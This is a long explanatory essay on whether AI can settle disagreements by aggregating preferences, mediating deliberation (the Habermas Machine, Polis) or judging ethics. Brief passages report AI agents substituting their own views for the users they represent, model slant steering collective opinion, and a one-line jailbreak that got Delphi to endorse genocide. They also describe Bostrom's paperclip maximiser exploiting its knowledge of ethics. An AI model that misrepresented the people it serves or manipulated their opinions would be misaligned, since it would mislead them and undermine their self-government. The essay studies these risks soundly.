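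California has argued over how much to credit homes for their solar power. For years its power companies gave many homes with solar panels a credit close to the full retail price for electricity they sent to the grid. In December 2022 the state's regulator cut the credit for new customers by about three-quarters. In 2024 the state's consumer advocate estimated that homes with solar panels were shifting about $8.5 billion a year onto other customers, while a consultant working for the solar industry calculated that those homes were saving other customers $1.5 billion.

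Better analysis could narrow the gap between those two figures, which depend largely on how much the panels save the grid. But people who agreed on the number could still disagree about whether a tenant should pay anything towards a homeowner's panels for the sake of cleaner air, or whether the state should keep its promises to people who bought panels under the old rules. An optimist can fairly answer that these problems are better than having to choose between clean power and affordable power. New options eased that conflict, but they also created gains and losses that someone had to divide.

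Some conflicts leave less room for inventing a solution that satisfies both sides. A law can't both permit and forbid the same abortion, and only one party can run the government. Technology may make such conflicts less frequent, as better contraception does by preventing unwanted pregnancies, but people will still disagree about what the law should be.

### Which disagreements evidence can settle

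Evidence can defeat a reason for supporting a policy if that reason depends on the policy's effects, but not if the supporter values the policy for its own sake. One supporter of a higher minimum wage may want it only because she expects it to reduce poverty, so evidence that it doesn't would remove her reason. Another may think it degrading for an employer to pay so little, whatever happens to employment.

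Surveys rarely separate these two people, because both say they support the policy. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledged that they had not asked economists what evidence would change their minds, and suggested that future surveys should. A capable machine could ask a whole population this question. The answers would give a much better estimate than the correlations do of how much disagreement analysis could remove.

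A person's final values can conflict, so the answers would not always be simple. When Stantcheva asked Americans about inheritance, 58% said that wealthy parents should be able to pass on everything they own, even if some children then start life much richer than others. But only 32% thought it fair for children from wealthy families to have better amenities, such as schools. Someone who thinks it unfair to tax the parents and unfair to favour their children has to decide which unfairness is worse. Evidence about how the tax affects saving or investment doesn't help with that decision.

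People can reason about final values. They can notice that they apply a principle to other people's families but not to their own, or find that they can't accept what it implies in a new case. When reasoning doesn't produce agreement, they can vote, strike a bargain or let different states make different choices, so Friedman was too pessimistic in thinking that they could only fight over such differences.

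## Could a machine work out what people want and add it up?

A government can act without first resolving a conflict of values. It can ask people what they want and add up the answers, and AI may make this much easier. Under this proposal, the machine needs no values of its own because it learns the public's. It would have to elicit people's preferences, predict those they haven't stated, and aggregate them into one collective ranking or choice. More capable AI should help with the first two tasks. Aggregation is harder to improve, because its main difficulty would remain even if everyone's preferences were known exactly.

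### Asking people what they want

Most polls and referendums offer a short list of answers. In 2016 British voters could choose only to stay in the European Union or leave it. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative Social Choice* that an intermediate option, which nobody could vote for, might have had much more support. An AI interviewer could let millions of people answer in their own words and ask them about anything unclear, which would have helped Oregon's telephone survey.

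The answers would still depend on how the machine asked. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give the example of secret and public voting. Secrecy protects people from pressure, while a public vote makes them answer to others for their choice. The two methods can produce different results, and neither has an obvious claim to show what people really want. (What they would want if they were better informed is a different question, and partly an ethical one.)

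### The voting cycle and Arrow's theorem

Suppose a machine has learned exactly how three residents rank three uses of the town's money: the flood wall (A), the clinic (B) and a tax cut (C).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | A | B | C |
| Resident 2 | B | C | A |
| Resident 3 | C | A | B |

Residents 1 and 3 prefer the wall to the clinic, residents 1 and 2 prefer the clinic to the tax cut, and residents 2 and 3 prefer the tax cut to the wall. Whatever the town chooses, two of the three residents would prefer the same other option. The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

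If the council votes on two options at a time, with the winner going on to a vote against the third, the order determines the result, so whoever sets the agenda can pick the winner without changing anyone's mind. If the first vote is between the wall and the clinic, the wall wins and then loses to the tax cut. If the first vote is between the clinic and the tax cut, the final winner is the wall. If it is between the tax cut and the wall, the final winner is the clinic.

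The American economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. In its usual modern form, his theorem concerns any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. It sets five conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- The collective ranking is consistent, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
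- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put a third.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions. Majority voting fails the consistency condition, as in the example of the three residents. Revel and Pénigaud give an example in which another rule, the Borda count, fails. Four voters rank a above b above c, two rank b above c above a, and one ranks c above b above a. If only first choices count, a wins with four votes out of seven. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, so b wins by 9 points to 8. Now suppose the two voters who put b first move c from second place to last. Option a then wins by 10 points to 9, although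 nobody has changed their mind about whether a is better than b.

More computing power, or even the ability to read minds, would not get a machine around Arrow's theorem, because the theorem already assumes that the voting rule has everyone's exact ranking and unlimited time. The machine's designers could choose which of the theorem's conditions to give up, but different choices can produce different winners, so they would need a reason for their choice.

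The theorem still allows a rule to work well most of the time. Suppose the council is choosing between walls of one, two and three metres, and each resident likes a height less the further it is from their favourite. Majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the middle resident's favourite wins. A cycle would need someone who preferred both the lowest and the highest wall to the one in between. A machine could check whether real opinions fit this pattern, and deliberative polls seem to bring opinions somewhat closer to it. Disputes about dividing money don't fit it, because however the town splits a grant among three neighbourhoods, two of them could gain by taking from the third.

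### Comparing gains and losses

Rankings show the order of people's preferences but not how much they care. The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that Arrow's result depends on this lack of information. Consistent rules become available if a government can also compare how much different people gain or lose. Suppose a machine could score how well off each resident would be under each option:

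| | A (wall) | B (clinic) | C (tax cut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Resident 2 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Resident 3 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 20 | 15 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Each resident still ranks the options the same way, but the cycle is gone. A council that wants the highest total should build the clinic. A council that gives priority to whoever ends up worst off should build the wall, which leaves nobody below 4. Both rules are consistent, and choosing between them is a value judgement.

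Setting the scale for comparing residents' points involves another value judgement. If a point for resident 3 stands for twice as much welfare as a point for the others, the totals become 24, 21 and 25, and the tax cut wins. Evidence can help to set the scale, and Sen thought rough comparisons were often enough. We can say without a precise measure that the emperor Nero would have gained less from burning Rome than the other Romans lost. But someone first has to decide whether the scale measures contentment, health or something else. A poor woman who has learned to expect little from life may lose hardly any contentment when the town closes her clinic, though she loses more of her health than anyone else. A machine could measure both losses perfectly, but the measurements would not determine which one the council should count.

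### Statements that both sides accept

Several existing systems don't try to rank every option. They look for statements that people with different opinions can support.

On Polis, a platform that Colin Megill launched in 2014, people write short statements about an issue and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. Taiwan used it to gather opinions on how to regulate Uber. Polis records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then reduces each row to a few numbers that capture the main patterns of agreement, and groups people whose numbers are similar. Finally, it identifies statements that have support in every group.

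Most people vote on only a few statements, so some systems predict the missing votes. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, reportedly gets 75% to 80% of them right. The social network X uses predictions in Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. Revel and Pénigaud give its formula for the rating of note *n* by user *u*:

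rating = m + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here m is a constant, i_u reflects how generously the user rates notes, and f_u × f_n measures how well the user's outlook matches the note's. The remaining term, i_n, is the support that outlook doesn't explain. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit the available ratings, then selects notes with a high i_n. If only one side likes a note, the outlook term accounts for most of its support, so the note is unlikely to appear.

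Bridging algorithms, which favour support across groups, can pick something that few people like. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, one statement has the support of 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans, while another has 30% and 35%. A bridging algorithm ranks the second higher because its support is at least 30% in both parties, while the first has only 10% in one of them. But if the parties are the same size, 45% of people support the first statement and only 32.5% support the second. Putting agreement between groups ahead of the number of people who agree may be wise in a bitterly divided country, but it is a political choice.

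### Representing several opinions

Fish and colleagues used language models to report several opinions in proportion to their support. Their method turns a group's written opinions into a fixed number of statements, each representing an equal share of the group. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. A model drafts a statement meant to satisfy 20 people as much as possible, then predicts how strongly each person would agree with it. The 20 who like it most leave the pool, and the model writes the next statement for the remaining 80.

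If the predictions and drafts are perfect, the method has a mathematical guarantee. Whenever at least 20 people would all be satisfied to a certain degree by the same possible statement, at least one of them gets a statement that satisfies them at least that much. The group cannot be ignored entirely, but some members may still be dissatisfied.

Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They built five statements from the opinions of 100 Americans, then matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements in equal groups. In the second sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The procedure may not fully explain these ratings, since Revel and Pénigaud note that participants liked statements a model wrote without it about as much.

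Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, call that first system largely a proof of concept. They proved a version of the guarantee that allows for imperfect predictions and weakens as the errors grow. They also took the length of each statement into account. If nine people hold one opinion and the tenth disagrees, two equally long statements would be misleading, so their rule gives nine-tenths of the words to the opinion held by the nine.

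Such a slate can include both sides of the abortion debate because it doesn't have to choose between them. It would give the town council an accurate account of who wants the wall, who wants the clinic and why, but the council would still need a rule for deciding how to spend the money.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to find a single statement that a whole group could endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) calls it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can produce agreement.

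Groups of about five people privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The machine combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the leading drafts to the participants, who rank the drafts themselves. They then criticise the winning draft, and the machine uses their criticisms to write new drafts for another vote.

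The simulated election uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs and resolves most cycles. Given the three residents' rankings, it would declare a three-way tie. An earlier version of the system combined scores instead of rankings, and the team tried two rules, one that counted everyone's score equally and one that considered only the most dissatisfied person. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that combining scores means weighing the strength of one person's preference against another's, which they consider questionable. Combining scores may also reward people who exaggerate. The designers avoided the comparisons that Sen's solution requires by going back to rankings, but Arrow's theorem then applied again.

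The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators. The researchers had trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. However, the mediators were not professionals, and their statements did not go through a critique round.

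Group members also moved closer to agreement. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge, so the mediation seems to have mattered. But when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, groups converged to a similar extent, which suggests the benefit came from having a mediator, not from AI in particular.

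The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of groups on average, and a text analysis found that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert evidence, so better facts about policy do not explain why its members changed their minds.

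### Criticism of the machine

*Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about a German newspaper article, reports that Habermas thought the researchers who named the machine after him had misunderstood his theory. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine overvalues agreement and limits people to stating and rating opinions in private. In Habermas's theory, people have to give each other reasons and respond to them, but participants in the experiments never spoke to one another.

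Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They said a group statement can describe a disagreement, and people might endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it. That seems a reasonable aim for a mediator, but it means that high endorsement may not show what the group wants to do.

People may also trust the result for the wrong reason. In a letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that participants may see the machine as objective because they misunderstand its design. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* gives the ranking method and the tuning of the models as examples of the design choices involved. A slant in the machine's writing could also affect the outcome. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models from several popular families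 lean in a consistent direction when they draft or improve texts on contested topics. Tessler's team found no link between the slant of the machine's statements and how opinions moved, but a different model might have more influence.

Later work also raises doubts about how much the simulated election adds. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested a version of the Habermas Machine with a small model and found no clear gain from letting it choose among more drafts, even as many as 50. This evidence is weaker than that from the original experiments, because language models scored the statements instead of people.

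Nobody yet knows how well the method would work for a whole town. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. If the tables took simple majority votes instead, a minority could win. With nine people at three tables of three, four people could outvote five by winning two tables by two votes to one. The machine looks for broad support at each table, which should reduce this danger, but the result might still depend on who sat where.

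### Letting AI stand in for citizens

Interviewing everyone about every decision would take a great deal of time, so some researchers have language models answer in people's place. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model, which then answered a long survey as each person. The model matched about 69% of people's answers, while the people repeated about 81% of their own answers two weeks later. The 85% accuracy that Revel and Pénigaud report for the model is relative to that consistency. Models given only demographic facts, such as age and race, did worse and showed more racial and ideological bias.

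For a public decision, the direction of a model's errors can matter more than their number. Suppose 52% of a town supports the wall, and a model predicts each resident's view correctly 85% of the time. If it is wrong equally often about supporters and opponents, it will predict 51.4% support and get the majority right. A second model that is wrong about 15% of supporters and no opponents would be right about 92% of residents, but it would predict 44.2% support and get the majority wrong.

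There is some evidence that models make the same errors. In *Habermolt* (2026), Low, Duys and colleagues ran a public website where AI agents take part in discussions for absent users, based on what they remember from earlier interviews. The opinions agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, on a scale where 1 means nearly identical in meaning, compared with 0.649 when agents had first interviewed users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same four words. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Still, agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view was replacing the user's. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a related problem,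 in which groups of models agree more than the people they imitate.

Agents can also differ in how well they argue. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran nearly 6,000 discussions in which agents represented invented people and divided a budget among four priorities. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those on Mistral Large had the least. If residents chose their own agents, someone with a better model or more aggressive instructions could have more say than a neighbour.

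The same study shows that a written consensus can easily hide a conflict. Anthis and colleagues first asked the agents to draft rules in ordinary language, and in 1,000 discussions the agents agreed at the earliest possible round. The researchers introduced the budget to force a choice between priorities. The town's choice between the wall and the clinic is a budget problem, so a statement that everyone endorses might not settle it.

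Anthis and colleagues had 746 participants try three methods: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent in their place, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, but sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Sending an agent could therefore be a good substitute for taking part when people would otherwise have no say.

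### Is there a collective will to discover?

Revel and Pénigaud argue that a political community has no collective will that exists before anyone measures it. Reasonable voting rules give different results from the same rankings, the rankings depend on how and where people are asked for them, and people don't agree on what "the will of the people" means. A more powerful machine could not get closer to the right answer, because no answer exists independently of the procedure that produces it.

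The experiment by Anthis and colleagues offers some support for this. People changed their views about the budget more when they joined the discussion than when they sent an agent. A machine that predicted their preferences in advance would have missed the views they formed by taking part.

Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the output of such systems should guide public debate but not bind anyone. It could reveal agreement that people had not noticed, or help them reconsider their own position. Treating it as the people's true will would be dangerous, because anyone who opposed it would then seem to be opposing what they themselves wanted. An elected government represents people imperfectly, and this leaves its opponents free to say that it has got them wrong. Voters can also understand how officials count ballots, but they can't easily check how a language model turned a paragraph of opinion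 into a score. (Whether a predicted vote could ever have the authority of a real one is a further question.)

Revel and Pénigaud themselves raise the objection that existing methods distort people's views too. A vote for a party expresses a single choice about dozens of issues, and a poll's results depend on its wording. Typically only about 8% to 13% of the people invited to a citizens' assembly accept, and the organisers usually set the question. A machine could interview people who never attend meetings, in whatever language they speak, and record their reasons as well as their choices. If there is no collective will, elections can't discover one any more than a machine can.

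This reply is convincing as far as it goes. The lack of a fixed collective will is no reason to prefer a ballot to a machine, and a machine might well represent people more fully. So the case against binding results must rest mainly on whether people can understand, check and challenge them. Better design could help people do this. Users of Low and colleagues' website can already correct what an agent has said in their name, and Tessler and colleagues propose showing people the machine's predictions about them so they can fix mistakes.

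A capable machine could also show how much the result depends on the voting method, by running the residents' preferences through every method that anyone in the town was willing to defend. If the wall won each time, the choice of method would not matter. If the winner changed, the residents would have to choose a method themselves, and they might find it easier to agree before they knew which project would win under each one.

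## Could a machine be a better judge of right and wrong?

A system that represents people perfectly will also reproduce their moral mistakes. An exact survey of white voters in Alabama in 1950 would have shown majority support for racial segregation. A different kind of system would form its own view of what is right, and might tell a town that its residents were wrong about how to weigh lives against years of life. Whether it could do this better than people depends on how well it reasons and on whether moral questions have correct answers.

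### Is there anything to get right?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, slavery would have been wrong even if everybody had approved of it, and there may be a correct choice between the flood wall and the clinic that the whole town has missed. A better reasoner might then find moral truths that people have missed, as AI has found proofs that mathematicians overlooked. Some realists think people grasp basic moral truths by reflection, roughly as they grasp the axioms of arithmetic. Others think goodness is a natural property, such as whatever makes lives go well, and that people could discover what it is in much the same way that chemists discovered that water is H2O.

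*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) sets out several rival views of moral claims. Error theorists think that moral claims presuppose objective moral facts and that no such facts exist, so the claims are false. Relativists think the truth of a moral claim varies between cultures or individuals. Non-cognitivists think moral statements cannot be true or false, because someone who calls cruelty wrong is expressing an attitude instead of describing a fact.

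If values depend on attitudes, a machine could still give people better information and show them where their attitudes conflict. But two fully informed residents with consistent attitudes might still disagree. Neither would be mistaken, so there would be no right answer for the machine to find.

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020 and found that 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. Lu suggests that if some moral claims are universally true, people and a sufficiently reflective AI might converge on them by testing their judgements against reasons and counterexamples. Agreement today would be weak evidence for realism, because language models learn from human writing and could be repeating what people already think. Disagreement would not refute realism, since one side might be wrong.

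### Making moral views consistent

The American philosopher John Rawls described a method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that both realists and their opponents can use. People start with their considered judgements, meaning the ones they make calmly and confidently, and look for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they revise whichever they trust less. They continue until their principles and judgements fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. In the wider version, they also consider rival moral theories and relevant facts.

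Suppose a councillor makes two confident judgements. She would save two people aged 75, with 10 years left each, rather than one person aged 30 with 50 years left. She would also build the clinic rather than the wall. With *a* points per death prevented and *b* per year of life added, as before, saving the two older people requires 2*a* + 20*b* to be greater than *a* + 50*b*, so *a* must be more than 30 times *b*. But choosing the clinic requires *a* to be less than about 17 times *b*, so no ratio fits both judgements.

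A machine could find such conflicts among thousands of judgements, far more than anyone can keep in mind, and show the councillor her options. She might give up one of the judgements, or keep both and reject the formula, perhaps because she thinks the clinic matters for reasons other than lives and years.

The result of reflective equilibrium depends on the judgements people start with. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make others suffer. Reflective equilibrium would not change that aim. A machine that started from most people's judgements would avoid Caligula's conclusions, but people with different religious or political convictions might still end up disagreeing.

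### Intelligence and goals

Even a machine that knew what was right might not aim at it. In a 2012 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could understand human ethics well enough to predict what people would object to, and use that knowledge to make more paperclips.

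Some realists reply that anyone who truly recognises that an action is wrong has some motive not to do it. If so, a machine clever enough to discover moral truths would also act on them to some extent. Derek Parfit, another realist, argued that some preferences are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about his own pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. The man has made no mistake about the facts, but his preference seems absurd. Caring only about paperclips may be irrational in the same way.

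Bostrom answered that a fully rational being might have to care about morality, but that a machine could be superb at prediction and planning without being fully rational. This protects the thesis by defining intelligence narrowly. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that warnings about superintelligence rely on a broader definition, in which a machine can think about anything, including whether its goals are worth having. But thinking about a goal need not change it. To conclude that paperclips are worthless, the machine would need some other standard to judge them by, and it might not have one.

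The thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Developers train language models on human writing and then on human standards, so the models' goals are not drawn at random from all possible goals. A council would still need separate evidence about what a machine can work out and about which goals guide its advice.

### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed a goal for superintelligent machines in 2004 that would not require programmers to write down the correct morality. He called it coherent extrapolated volition. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should give him box B. Yudkowsky wanted a machine to do something similar for the whole of humanity:

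1. The machine models what each person now believes and wants.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together.
3. It checks how far to trust each prediction. A person's future wishes might be unpredictable or contradictory, or so far from their present views that they would struggle to understand them.
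4. It looks for clear wishes that many people would share and few would strongly oppose.
5. It acts on those wishes and otherwise leaves people alone. It needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer everyone towards one particular future.

People's wishes can cohere even if they don't agree on everything. Suppose three residents now put the ratio of *a* to *b* at 5, 10 and 60. If they knew more and talked for longer, they would settle on 8, 12 and 15. They would still disagree about the ratio, but all three would choose the clinic because every figure is below 17. If they would settle on 8, 12 and 40 instead, they would still disagree about the clinic.

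The proposal has an advantage for anyone unsure whether moral truths exist. If they do, better-informed and more thoughtful people might find them, and if they don't, the result is at least based on what people care about.

One difficulty is deciding whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky wanted to count everyone alive, partly so that nobody would have a reason to fight over the machine. But the flood wall will also affect people who live by the river in 50 years, and those not yet born have no wishes to extrapolate. Animals have interests too, but it is unclear what it would mean for an animal to know more, as extrapolating its wishes would require.

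The choice of better conditions also affects the answer. A resident might come to favour the wall after a month with families who had lost their homes to a flood, or the clinic after a month on a hospital ward. She would know more in both cases. Yudkowsky proposed to solve this by having the machine extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to. But someone would first have to choose the machine's method for working out what they would want.

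Finally, people's wishes might not converge. In that case, leaving people alone may be a sensible rule for a superintelligence that could remake the world, but it is less useful to a town council. If the council does nothing, the river still floods and the town still has no clinic, an outcome that some residents will like better than others do.

### Asking people to rate a machine's ethics

Nobody has built a machine that can extrapolate humanity's wishes. Researchers have instead tested systems that answer moral questions, starting with some that copied human verdicts. MedEthEx, from 2006, learned from a medical ethicist. She scored possible responses to a patient against four duties, such as respect for autonomy, and marked the one she thought right. At best, the program could predict what she would say, and *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that it could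 not learn from two trainers who disagreed.

Delphi, a model the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. People who checked its answers accepted about 92% of them, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as more robust to small changes in context than some other models of the period. But users soon got Delphi to approve of genocide by adding that it would make everybody happy.

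Later models write whole arguments that many people like. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Nine hundred Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that the raters thought the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

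*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports a similar comparison using the older GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas published after the model's release. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style, and their raters included clergy and academics who specialise in ethics. Overall, people chose the model's advice 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

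In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues varied what participants knew about the advice:

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% suggests that people became less wary of AI once they had read its advice. However, part of the rise may be due to a change in the question. People were first asked whose advice they would prefer to receive, and later which advice was more useful. The smaller gap between the last two rows is better evidence that people rate advice lower when they know a machine wrote it.

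These ratings measure how good the advice seems. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks it "wrongheaded" to treat the average opinion of casual online raters as more reliable than Appiah's. Terwiesch himself says in the same article that a persuasive adviser can convince people that its advice is good. Dillion's team found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may account for some of its lead. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes a similar criticism of an earlier comparison between GPT-4 and university students.

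### Testing the reasoning

Other researchers have tried to test how a model reaches its answer. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked with Google DeepMind on a plan for such tests, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter (UAB Reporter, 2026). In one case he and his co-authors cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a short written reply. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

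*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 freely available models as moral assistants, dividing moral reasoning into two steps. The models first had to derive a rule for a particular situation from an abstract value, such as turning the sanctity of life into a rule for a doctor whose patient wants help to die. They then had to apply the rule by working out whether an action broke it. When the models wrote their own reasoning, 17 of the 18 did better at applying rules than at deriving them. One of the best scored 98% on applying rules and 80% on deriving them.

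Choosing a rule probably involves more judgement than applying it, so this is evidence, though limited, that machines are weakest where values matter most. The program's grades for the reasoning matched those of human graders only about 75% of the time. Galatolo and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, and today's models are far more capable than any they tested.

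Newer studies are more favourable. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote 23,018 criteria for good moral reasoning about 1,000 cases. Leading models' answers met only around 60% to 75% of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this was unfair, because the experts had listed everything a good answer might include while the models had just written an answer. They asked models to list criteria too. On a sample of 100 cases, the lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' criteria. In another comparison, the experts missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of the experts'.

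However, four small models did almost as well, covering 81% to 86%. Either moral considerations are easy to list, or the AI judge used a loose standard to compare the lists. A public decision also requires weighing the considerations, which is harder than listing them. The council could learn from any of these models that both lives and years matter, but it needs to know how much each one matters.

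In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could ignore distractions. They gave eight models 1,000 invented cases, then added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated conversations. The models listed different numbers of morally relevant features, but the content of their lists stayed much the same. An earlier study cited by Zhu and Lazar found that irrelevant emotional text could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%. The two results are compatible, since a model might notice the same considerations but weigh them differently.

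There is also evidence that models misjudge how good or bad actions are, if human opinion is the standard. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with the real ratings but were clearly off in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. A machine can therefore rank actions in roughly the same order as people but misjudge how much worse one is than another, which a council has to know when it trades one good against another.

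### Prewitt's missing yardstick

The models' ratings differed from people's, but that doesn't prove the models were wrong. *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?* (Prewitt, 2024) argues that nobody can ever be confident that a machine judges values better than people do. Human moral judgements are fallible, so a machine could in principle improve on them, but showing that it had would require a standard to measure it against. Neither ordinary users nor philosophers can provide one, because their own judgement is in question. A formal test wouldn't be neutral either, because it has to assume some view of what goodness is.

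Prewitt compares this with chess. Players learn from chess programs and can be sure the programs are better, because the rules determine who wins. Values have no such rules, so he argues that people who let machines influence their values will have no sure way to tell whether they are improving, as chess players do, or getting worse "like citizens in thrall to a demagogue".

He also describes how a machine could appear to improve without changing. Suppose its answers match those of 70% of people, and each year a fifth of those who disagree adopt its answer because thinking the question through takes effort. After five years, its answers match those of 90%. A test that scored the machine against public opinion would record this as great progress in its moral judgement.

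People do seem willing to move in this way. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 volunteers 18 moral dilemmas, most of them with scripted answers meant to go against common moral views. Some volunteers heard the answers from six actors posing as fellow participants, and others heard a synthetic voice they believed was an AI, which gave either just the answer or the answer with a sentence or two of justification. A control group heard no answers.

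When the AI gave answers without reasons, it influenced people much less than the actors did. When it gave reasons, people conformed about as much as they did to the actors. The volunteers also wrote their answers down privately. In the group with actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, so many people were only pretending to agree. With the AI that gave reasons, only 2.6% did, which suggests that people had accepted its answers. Venerina and colleagues think the change might last, but they didn't test this. Their description of the script is inconsistent about which kind of moral reasoning it favoured, so the experiment shows that people were swayed but not whether their judgement got worse.

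### Checks that need no answer key

Researchers could guard against the false progress that Prewitt describes by recording people's answers before anyone consults the machine, or by continuing to test it against people who don't use it. That would show whether the machine or the public had changed, but not which was right.

Prewitt's larger argument may also rule out recognising better moral judgement in people. There is no independent standard for human moral judgement either, yet most people are confident that the campaigners who opposed slavery judged better than the traders who profited from it. He accepts that people rightly let other humans influence their values. If they can recognise better judgement in one another without an independent standard, he needs a further reason why they could never recognise it in a machine.

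People usually rely on partial checks, and some of these work for machines. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose judging models by whether their reasoning is reasonable and consistent, rather than by whether their verdicts are correct. A machine that gives opposite answers to the same question in two formats must be wrong at least once, whatever the truth about ethics. But a consistent machine may still be badly wrong, like Gibbard's Caligula.

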